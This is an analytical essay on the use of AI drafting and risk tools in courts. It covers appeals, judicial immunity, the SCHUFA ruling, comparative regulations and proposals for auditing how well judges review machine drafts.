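*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) bases rights to an explanation on the value of being able to contest a decision. By that standard, a Public Safety Assessment is easy to explain, because a lawyer can recompute it item by item. A language model's draft is much harder to explain. Even if the court disclosed its instructions to the model and the documents it supplied, nobody could fully list the principles that led the model to reject a receipt.

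### How many errors appeals can correct

Appeals, which courts often cite as the remedy for mistakes, can correct only the mistakes that parties raise, and most parties do not appeal. In the Pakistani districts that Mehmood and colleagues studied, there were about 19 appeals for every 1,000 resolved cases. If 50 of every 1,000 rulings were wrong, about 31 wrong rulings would still stand even if every appeal challenged a wrong ruling and succeeded.

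It can be sensible for the losing party not to appeal. If the boiler customer has a 60 percent chance of recovering her $500, an appeal is worth $300 to her on average. If fees and a day off work cost more than that, she would lose money on average by appealing. Errors in small cases are therefore the least likely to reach an appeal court, and small cases are the ones courts most want to automate.

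Appeals work better against a mistake that one system repeats everywhere. If 500 customers lose for the same wrong reason and each independently has a 1 percent chance of appealing, the chance that at least one appeals is over 99 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). One successful appeal could correct all future cases, but by then the other customers may have missed their deadlines to appeal. A debt collector could also drop its claim against a customer who appeals, to avoid a ruling that would hurt it in other cases.

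Appeal courts also defer to trial judges. In *Loomis*, Roggensack explained that Wisconsin courts presume a sentence to be reasonable because the trial judge is best placed to weigh the relevant factors and the defendant's demeanor. If a judge signed a draft without examining the file, that reason no longer applies, but the appeal court usually cannot know this and may defer anyway.

### The case for a human judge

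Some people would object to a machine judge even if it explained its decisions and never made a mistake. Peluso Lopes draws on decades of psychological research to explain why. People care about winning, but their view of the court and their willingness to obey it depend more on how fair they think the procedure is. According to the psychologist Tom Tyler, they want to present their side, to feel that the authority is trying to be fair, to be respected as members of society, and to see that the court is neutral. A machine might seem neutral, but it is harder to see how it could show respect or try to be fair.

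A practical reason to keep human judges is that they can respond to facts no designer anticipated, for example that a customer reported a defect a day late because she was in the hospital. Judicial independence is also a concern, and Winter includes it among the liberal democratic values he uses to compare human and artificial judges. A government that wanted to influence a thousand judges would have to pressure many of them, and some would probably complain. If the judges all used the same system, the government would only have to influence whoever writes that system's instructions.

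In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human judge: accuracy, people's interest in participating and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider harms to society. He concludes that none of them supports such a right. Human decisions can also be inaccurate, opaque and indifferent to what people say. He instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning roughly that the machine's predictions should match what happens.

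Huq's proposal suits risk scores better than rulings. Researchers can compare a risk score with later arrests, but no later event shows whether a delay of six days was reasonable or whether a court should have excused a late complaint. Calibration also describes a group of decisions, so it would not help a customer who could prove that the system had ignored her receipt.

Eugene Volokh goes further than Huq. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he argues that an AI judge that is secure against hacking should be assessed by how well its opinions persuade expert evaluators, not by whether they come from human judgment, since nobody can directly observe a human judge's thinking either. He would accept software that regularly won opinion-writing competitions.

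Volokh is right that a flawed process does not become good because a human carries it out. But persuasiveness is a poor measure of correctness, as with the writing scores in Pakistan, and even evaluators with the full case files could test only a sample. For the other cases, the court would need a procedure that lets the parties point out mistakes, so process matters even to someone who cares only about output.

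### Delay and cost

A right to a human judge has little value to someone who can't afford to go to court. Article 6 guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time, and Peluso Lopes accepts that AI could improve access to justice by reducing backlogs and the cost of small disputes.

Suppose the heating firm has overcharged a customer by $500. A human judge would rule correctly 95 percent of the time, but suing would cost her $600 in fees and lost wages that she could not recover. She would lose $125 on average, so she does not sue, and her claim is never decided. A free automated procedure would be worth $450 to her on average, even if it were right only 90 percent of the time.

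The example assumes that the weaker party brings the case, but in Germany's payment-order procedure, private citizens file only a small share of applications. Making it cheaper to sue can help people recover small sums, but it also helps large creditors pursue people who may not respond. Gentile argues that AI can't fully solve the courts' problems with delay and public criticism, because judicial authority also depends on people's ability to participate and contest decisions.

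A court could offer a fast automated decision and let either side demand a human judge afterward. This would preserve most of the savings if few people used the right, but low use could mean either that people were satisfied or that they did not understand the letter explaining it. Charging for the human judge would make the arrangement worse, because parties who could not afford the fee would have to accept the automated decision.

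### When the human judge is nominal

A court might satisfy the public's wish for a human judge even if the judge barely reviews the algorithm's decisions. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, even a cursory human review closed the gap in perceived fairness between an algorithm's decisions and a human's.

This effect was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing," in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process seem legitimate.

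A nominal human judge therefore appears able to earn unmerited trust, at least among people who read a description of the procedure. Someone who has just lost her own case might care more about how carefully the judge looked at it, but she couldn't tell that from a signed ruling. If the judge's name made her more willing to accept the result, she might also be less likely to appeal, and the court would lose a chance to discover any mistake.

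These results weaken any argument for human judges that rests only on how fair people think a procedure is, because a judge who signs every decision without reading it could still make the procedure seem fair. The better argument is that a human judge must be able to change the outcome in response to what a party says, and must have enough time and information to do so.

### SCHUFA and the decision behind the decision

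Under European law, a decision can count as automated even if a human nominally makes it. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it disclosed her score and broadly how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

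The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court held that calculating a credit score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to consumers with insufficient scores. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding.

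The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because it had not decided anything. She could not get one from the lender either, because lenders generally do not know how the agency calculates its scores.

An automated decision of this kind is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorizes it with suitable safeguards. Those safeguards must include the right to have a human intervene, to express one's view and to contest the decision.

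*SCHUFA* concerned consumer credit, and the court did not consider whether a judge's ruling could count as automated in the same sense. The GDPR applies to civil courts, although ordinary data protection authorities can't supervise them when they act as courts. Criminal cases come under a separate EU directive with a similar restriction on automated decisions. The reasoning in *SCHUFA* could therefore apply to a court whose judges sign a system's output in almost every case, but this will remain uncertain until a court rules on it.

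Risk scores like those in the American studies would probably not meet the *SCHUFA* test, because judges override them so often. Draft rulings might meet it, but a high rate of agreement between judges and drafts would not prove this on its own. A court applying the test to judges would also need to examine what they did before signing, such as whether they opened the evidence and how often they caught planted errors.

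The concern about a gap in protection applies most clearly when a private company supplies the tool. A judge who uses such a tool may know no more about its method than the lender knew about SCHUFA's. Payment orders are different because national law can authorize them and a debtor can bring in a human judge by objecting.

If a court found that its judges' rulings were automated decisions, the losing party would gain a right to human intervention. In practice, another judge would review the case. That judge might have the same draft and just as many files waiting, so the second review could be as nominal as the first.

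## Who is accountable, and what the rules require

A second judge may repeat the first one's mistake, so a losing party may want a different remedy, such as compensation. Suppose the boiler customer learns that a language model left her $500 payment out of its draft ruling and that the judge signed it without opening the file. The court's managers had bought the tool to reduce a backlog, a company had built it, and the legislature had declined to fund more judges. All of them contributed to the wrong ruling, but she would have trouble getting compensation from any of them.

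### Suing the judge

In 2026 a US federal court considered whether a litigant can sue a judge for leaving a ruling to AI. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, the Nevada state judge in his divorce case. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Parlade had denied five of his motions in a single document because they lacked the required phrase "Memorandum of Points and Authorities." Phillips replied that the phrase was there, but not in capital letters. He concluded that software had read his motions and that nobody had checked its work.

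Judges in the United States have absolute immunity from damages claims over their judicial acts, even if they act maliciously or exceed their authority. They lose it only if the act was not judicial or if they clearly had no jurisdiction at all. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied, because a judge who delegates all her decisions has not performed a judicial act.

Judge Gloria Navarro rejected this argument in *Phillips v. Parlade* on August 12, 2026, and dismissed the case for good. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, quotes the core of her opinion. She considered whether the act was a normal judicial function, whether it took place in chambers, whether the dispute centered on a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in her official capacity. Navarro wrote that issuing a ruling "is clearly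 a normal judicial function." The dispute concerned Phillips's own case, and he did not allege that anything happened outside chambers. He also cited no authority for his claim that Parlade lost jurisdiction by delegating.

Under this test, protection depends on the kind of act, not on how the judge performed it, so a judge who reads none of the pages is as protected as one who reads them all. The Tennessee Supreme Court, by contrast, examined how a judge had reached his decision when it refused to treat a lawyer's grounds as the court's own. The two rulings are compatible because the Tennessee case was about whether an order could stand, and the Nevada case was about whether a judge could be liable for damages.

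Navarro did not find that Parlade had used AI or decide whether such use would be lawful, as Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* notes. Berman sees no fact in the decision that supports the allegation. Navarro's opinion does not bind other courts, and Phillips was a weak plaintiff. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), a magistrate judge had counted at least ten federal cases he had brought over alleged misconduct related to state courts, none of them successful. But a plaintiff with better evidence would probably lose too, since Navarro found immunity even assuming that Parlade had relied wholly on AI.

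The usual justification for immunity is that a judge who feared lawsuits might favor whichever party was more likely to sue. This argument applies equally to judges who use software. Immunity also means that damages do not raise *L*, which in the model of checking is the judge's personal loss from signing a wrong ruling.

### Appeal, discipline and removal

A judge's immunity from damages does not stop the customer from appealing, and an appeal court can reverse the judgment without deciding whether the judge did anything improper. Appeals matter because a judge's error has legal force until someone overturns it. "When judges do it, it becomes the law," Schlegel told the ABA Journal in *How do judges use generative AI*.

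An appeals court may not know whether AI played any part in a case. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed a ruling by a district judge who had told the Wall Street Journal that he used AI as an adjunct in a case about Texas election law. "Whether it was this case is uncertain," the appeals judges wrote, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). They warned that the public must not come to think that federal judges outsource their work.

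Judges are disciplined for misconduct, not for ordinary legal errors. Under the US federal judicial conduct law, a chief judge may dismiss a complaint that is directly related to the merits of a decision. This stops people from using complaints to punish judges for unpopular rulings. A complaint that the judge wrongly disbelieved the boiler customer would probably fail. A complaint that she never opened the file might succeed, but the customer would need evidence of what she did in her office.

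In February 2026, India's Supreme Court considered a trial court order that cited fake, AI-generated judgments. It declared that a decision based on such judgments "is not an error in the decision-making" but misconduct, Hindustan Times' *Gujarat HC bars AI use for adjudication, verdicts* reports. This gives judges a stronger reason to look up citations. It does less to address omitted evidence, which is harder to detect, and a strict version of the rule could punish a judge for a single honest oversight.

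In the United States, Neals and Wingate explained their faulty rulings in letters to the director of the federal courts' administrative office, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025). The public learned how the errors happened largely because a senator asked about them.

Removal is even rarer. Congress can remove a federal judge only by impeachment in the House and conviction in the Senate, while states use combinations of disciplinary commissions, legislatures and elections. A judge would hardly be removed for failing to read one draft, but might be for doing so over several years. Judges' immunity from damages does not protect them from criminal charges. JURIST's *US federal judge rules Wisconsin judge cannot claim immunity* describes a case, unrelated to AI, in which a judge had to face charges of obstructing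 immigration enforcement.

### The court, the vendor and the legislature

A clerk who ran the drafting tool would probably share the judge's immunity. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* explains that this immunity extends to court staff who carry out integral parts of the judicial function. Buying the tool is different, because choosing software looks more like hiring staff than deciding a case. In *Forrester v. White* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a judge who dismissed a probation officer was acting as an administrator and did not have absolute immunity. But the customer would still face the state's own immunity and would have to show that the purchase, not the judge's signature, caused her loss.

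The vendor can also point to the judge's signature. Its contract is with the court, and it can say that it supplied only a draft, which the law made the judge responsible for checking. A rule requiring a human to decide therefore protects vendors as well as litigants.

Few courts have ruled on such claims. In July 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed a lawsuit over the disciplinary referral of a lawyer who had filed a brief with AI-generated errors. Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026) reports that the court officials were immune and that the judge declined to take up the state-law product liability claims against OpenAI. The ruling did not decide whether those claims could succeed in a state court.

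England and Wales have no special liability law for AI, but a government-backed taskforce thinks existing law can deal with it. The taskforce's examples of professional negligence include failing to test a tool and failing to notice errors or bias in its output, according to Legal Cheek's *Lawyers risk being sued for failing to use AI* (2026). It also thinks lawyers could be liable for not using AI, so the threat of lawsuits could encourage them to adopt AI tools as well as check them.

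A new EU directive on product liability covers software, but only for harm such as injury, damage to property or loss of data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as that of a customer who wrongly has to pay $500.

The legislature is the hardest to sue, since legislators are generally immune for their votes, but it can most easily pay. Michigan and Australia eventually compensated victims of their automated systems from public funds. In *Köbler* (2003), the EU's top court held that a member state may have to pay damages when its highest court manifestly breaks EU law. The state pays, and the judges do not have to defend themselves. A compensation scheme for machine-assisted rulings could work the same way. If the court's own budget funded it, managers would also have a reason to care how well judges check drafts.

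The law reform charity JUSTICE (2025), which is unrelated to the Chinese drafting system of that name, proposes a duty to act responsibly for everyone involved in deploying AI in the justice system, including the managers and vendors who decide how much a judge has to check and how hard the checking is. The duty would be useful to the customer only if a regulator or court could enforce it.

### What seven sets of rules demand

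The rules below differ in legal force. The EU's AI Act is binding, but an amending law has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems used in courts to December 2, 2027. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is addressed to senior judges and the officials who work with them. California has court rule 10.430. China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion in 2022, and Brazil's judicial council adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025.

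Colombia's rules come from Constitutional Court judgment T-323 of 2024, about the judge who had included his exchange with ChatGPT in a ruling on a child's health care. The court found no breach of due process because he had decided the case before consulting the chatbot. India's Supreme Court published draft regulations in June 2026, which the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described as a draft in late November.

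| | What is off-limits | What people must learn | What counts as human review | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Leaving the final decision to AI, according to the preamble | That a high-risk system helped decide about them | A trained person can interpret, reject or stop the system | The provider, then a national authority that may not interfere with judging |
| England and Wales | AI that determines outcomes or displaces a judge's reasoning; unapproved tools | No general duty for judges to describe preparatory work | The judge reviews, verifies and approves every output | A steering group under the lead judge for AI |
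| California | Confidential data in public tools; unlawful discrimination | That AI produced a public document, if it produced all of it | Reasonable steps to find and correct errors | Each court, under its own policy |
| China | AI that replaces the judge | What a tool does and where its limits lie | The judge decides and uses the output only for reference | Authorities within the court system |
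| Brazil | Tools that prevent human review; predicting crime from personal traits | Nothing in the ruling unless the judge chooses, but the court's system must log the use | The judge supervises and finalizes the text | A national committee and the courts |
| Colombia | AI that replaces a judge's reasoning | That the judge used AI, and how | The judge verifies the output | Appeal courts, with guidelines from the judiciary's governing council |
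| India (draft) | Outcomes by algorithm alone; risk scores; opaque systems where liberty is at stake | That AI "materially" assisted the court | A court officer verifies the output, with exceptions | Court committees and annual audits |

Under the EU's AI Act, the rules for court software depend on how the vendor classifies it. Annex III, point 8, lists the uses that count as high-risk. Recital 61 excludes purely administrative support, such as removing names from judgments, and Article 6 exempts some tools that only perform a preparatory task. A vendor could argue that producing a timeline from a case file is only preparatory, even though an omission from that timeline could decide the case. The vendor makes this assessment itself and must document it.

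Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware" of what it calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and can disregard or reverse that output. An on-screen warning and a "reject" button might largely meet this duty, although warnings have had mixed results. Article 26 requires the court to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and "necessary support," which could include enough time. But neither article requires anyone to measure whether judges catch errors.

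California's rule covers court staff in all their work, but covers judges only in tasks outside their adjudicative role. When judges decide cases, a separate, non-binding standard recommends similar precautions. A research attorney who uses a model to draft a ruling must therefore check the model's output, while the judge who signs the ruling is only advised to do so.

Brazil classifies drafting support as low-risk if the judge supervises the work and produces the final version according to her own instructions. This assumes that the judge will review the draft carefully, but she may be less careful because accepting it is convenient. However, Brazil is the only one of the seven that clearly requires an automatic internal record each time a judge uses generative AI to help write a ruling. An auditor could use this record to find the drafts worth examining.

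### England and India in more detail

The position statement for England and Wales came from Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that he had used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023, and that he could recognize an acceptable text because he already knew the answer. That was real review, but it worked because he could check a short passage from memory. He could not have checked a summary of a long, unfamiliar file that way.

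Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the statement requires approved tools to keep data in the UK and have no access to the web. These conditions protect confidential information but do not help a judge notice a missing receipt. The judiciary's pilots are more relevant because they have also examined how reliable the output is and how much human checking it needs. Publishing the results would help other courts decide which tasks are worth automating.

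Parties may learn more about AI use by witnesses than by the judge. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) does not generally oblige judges to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. An advisory body has recommended that witnesses certify that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements, and that experts declare any such use in their reports. Its terms of reference did not cover judges' use of AI, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026).

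India's draft rules have the strictest bans. No authority could later permit risk scores for flight risk, reoffending or bail, according to The Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts*. A court that wanted to use something like the Public Safety Assessment would have to argue that a fixed table of points is not AI. The rules would still allow AI to help with drafting, according to Business Standard's *SC releases draft rules for use of AI in courts*.

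The exceptions for ordinary work are much looser. Mondaq's *Human Primacy In The Age Of Algorithms* notes that officers may skip verification if they record their reasons, and that whole classes of certified administrative tools count as compliant. An overloaded court could routinely record "urgent" as the reason. The draft also contains a presumption in favor of responsible AI adoption and a regulation titled "Innovation over Restraint," so an officer who insists on checking everything may find little support.

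Disclosure in India would depend on whether AI "materially" assisted the court. A judge who thinks a summary only saved her some reading may not consider it material. If the summary left out the customer's payment, it was decisive, but the judge would not know that and so would have no reason to disclose it.

In April 2026 the Gujarat High Court, one of India's regional courts, banned AI from drafting judgments but allowed judges to use it to improve a draft's language and structure. Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms* warns that such edits can change a text's meaning. It also argues that courts need committees with technical staff who can choose tools and monitor their performance, because a policy that only states principles gives judges no way to audit a vendor.

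### The same words in different courts

Judges in legal systems as different as those of China, England and India agree that AI should only assist. Liu Guixiang, a judge of China's Supreme People's Court, said in September 2025 that humans must make final decisions (Yoo, 2025, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*).

But jurisdictions that use the same words may differ in who does the checking. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) compares China with the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In the three common law countries, "reliability" means accuracy in the individual case, which the opposing parties test, with sanctions afterward for those who file false material. Chinese courts aim for reliability across the whole system through central supervision. "Transparency" gives parties in common law courts something to contest, while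 in China it lets supervisors see the process.

Brazil's internal log and India's notice of material assistance each miss something, so a court could adopt both. The boiler customer can point out an omission that no supervisor would notice, but only if someone shows her the software's summary. A supervisor with access to thousands of files can find that a model rejects every handwritten receipt, which no single customer could see. The log would help a supervisor but not a party, and the notice would help a party who knew what to ask for next.

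### Testing the rule that a human must decide

Suppose three human judges sign the same draft in favor of the boiler firm. The first reads the file and chooses the outcome before asking for a draft. The second reads the draft and opens only the invoice it cites. The third signs after 30 seconds. All three have the legal power to refuse.

The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) quotes India's draft as forbidding any outcome reached "through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone." If a signature counts as a human contribution, even the 30-second judge complies. England's requirement to review and verify every output is stricter, and she clearly breaks it. But the court's ordinary records would look the same for all three judges, so the requirement would be hard to enforce against her.

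The rule can also forbid the wrong thing. A procedure like Germany's payment order would be hard to reconcile with India's ban. That order states that the court has not checked the claim, and any objection cancels it. If a judge signs a ruling unread, the customer gets no such warning and has to pay for an appeal to overturn it. Someone who cares about actual control over outcomes might reasonably prefer the automated order.

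Still, the rule prevents some handovers. A court cannot lawfully connect a drafting tool directly to its system for issuing judgments, and the law supports a judge who disagrees with the software if a manager objects. The rule also gives a party a legal argument if evidence emerges that nobody read the file, but it provides no way to obtain that evidence. Phillips had to infer from capital letters that no human had read his motions.

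### Green's objection and the named judge

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, argues that these policies can do harm. Of the 41 he surveyed, some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials be free to depart from an algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can recognize and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green finds that research does not support this.

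His second step is to argue that an oversight rule that does not work is worse than no rule. The promise of a human in charge makes people more willing to accept a tool they would otherwise reject as too inaccurate or unfair. Agencies and vendors can then blame the official who failed to catch an error, even though they chose the tool and the official's working conditions. Without the rule, the agency would have to defend the tool itself.

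Green proposes to put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

The evidence from courts supports part of this argument. In one American city, most bail judges made worse decisions when they overrode an algorithm, and people in experiments approved of human review even when it was cursory. But Green's claim about human ability is too strong as a general rule. Reviewers in Los Angeles made fewer errors with an assistant designed to make checking easy, so oversight can work for some tasks. This is compatible with his proposal, which would require a court to show that oversight works for the specific task.

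Defenders of the existing rules can reply that a named judge gives the parties someone to hold to account. The Gujarat policy makes each judge "fully and personally responsible" for every order in her name, and Birss took the same view of his ChatGPT paragraph. A judge who signs an order must answer to an appeal court and perhaps a disciplinary body, and she may also care about her reputation. These reasons to be careful don't apply to software, and if a committee of managers and vendors were responsible instead, its members could keep blaming each other.

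This reply is right that somebody must answer for each ruling. But the boiler customer cannot sue the judge, has reason to appeal only if the sum is large enough, and cannot complain convincingly without knowing what the judge did. Naming the judge therefore helps most when the error is visible in the ruling, as with a fake citation.

Holding only the judge accountable can also be unfair to her. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she had little power to control. If a court gives a judge 15 minutes to check a ten-page draft against a 200-page file, the managers who set that schedule share the blame for what she misses. India's draft places accountability exclusively on the human officer, which would make it harder to hold those managers accountable. A better rule would keep the judge responsible for the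 ruling and require the court to show that its judges can do the checking it expects of them.

### Edit logs and time records

A court could start by saving each draft with the signed ruling, along with a record of the edits and the documents the judge opened. This costs little, since most software can record this information automatically. The log could show, for example, that nobody opened a receipt before the court rejected it.

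Edits alone are harder to interpret. If 95 percent of drafts are correct, a perfect reviewer would make changes of substance to only 5 percent of them. A judge who wanted to look diligent could also rewrite a few sentences without checking anything. The log is more useful when an auditor already knows that a draft was wrong, because it shows whether the judge changed the faulty part.

Records of how long a judge spends on each file can similarly rule out a full review but cannot prove that one took place. A judge who signs four minutes after first opening a 200-page file cannot have read it all, since she would have had to read 50 pages a minute. If the file stayed open for an hour, she may have read it carefully or been away from her desk. Time records also miss work done on paper, and some cases require reading only a few pages.

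Both records put judicial independence at risk. A chief judge who dislikes a colleague's rulings could search her logs for a reason to discipline her, and a government might demand the logs of judges who rule against it. Managers could also take a minimum time meant to ensure careful work and use it as a speed target. Courts could reduce these risks by giving each judge her own record and giving managers only court-wide totals. Individual logs would need rules, set in advance, about who may open them and why.

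### Re-deciding cases and publishing error rates

In the most informative check, a second judge decides a sample of cases blind, and the court compares how often judges disagree with and without a draft. The Pakistani trial did not include this check.

Measuring how drafts affect disagreement between judges takes a lot of work. Suppose two judges disagree in 10 percent of cases decided without a draft, and the court wants to know whether drafts raise this to 15 percent. With standard assumptions (a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference), it needs about 680 files decided with a draft and 680 without. At two hours per file, that is 2,720 hours, or 1.7 years of work for a judge who works 1,600 hours a year. A court with 600 judges could spare that time, but a court with ten would lose 17 percent of its capacity for a year, so small courts would have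 to share a study.

A second judge may be wrong, and using her answer to reprimand the first would pressure judges to decide as their colleagues would. The study should therefore measure the tool and the procedure, not individual judges. The court would also have to decide in advance what to do about a ruling that now looks clearly wrong. Telling the parties could reopen a final judgment, but keeping quiet would leave a known injustice in place.

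Courts could then publish the error rates for each tool and type of case, which would add little to the cost of the study. Litigants would know when a ruling is worth a closer look, and vendors would have to compete on accuracy. But estimates from small samples are imprecise. If reviewers find four wrong rulings in a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 10 percent. If they find 40 in 1,000, the range narrows to about 3 to 5 percent.

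Publishing a rate for each judge would be more dangerous. Parties might try to avoid certain judges, politicians could attack those with the worst figures, and judges might refuse difficult cases where disagreement is common. In 2019 France made it a crime to reuse judges' names from published decisions to evaluate, compare or predict their professional conduct. Rates for whole courts avoid most of these problems, except in a court with only one or two judges.

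Someone also has to run these checks. England's steering group approves AI tools and is the "sole route for oversight" of them, while India's draft calls for in-house audits. People who chose a tool have a reason not to find its failures. A government ministry would be less attached to that choice, but it may be a party in the cases it audits. When a member of the House of Lords asked about safeguards for AI in the courts, the Ministry of Justice replied in *Courts* (2025) that the independent judiciary has its own procedures and policies.

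A judicial council could instead hire outside auditors, give them access to the files under a duty of confidentiality, and publish their findings. If judges were missing too many errors in cases with handwritten documents, for example, the council could withdraw the tool from those cases or give judges more time for them. It could do either without disciplining a judge for how she decided a case.
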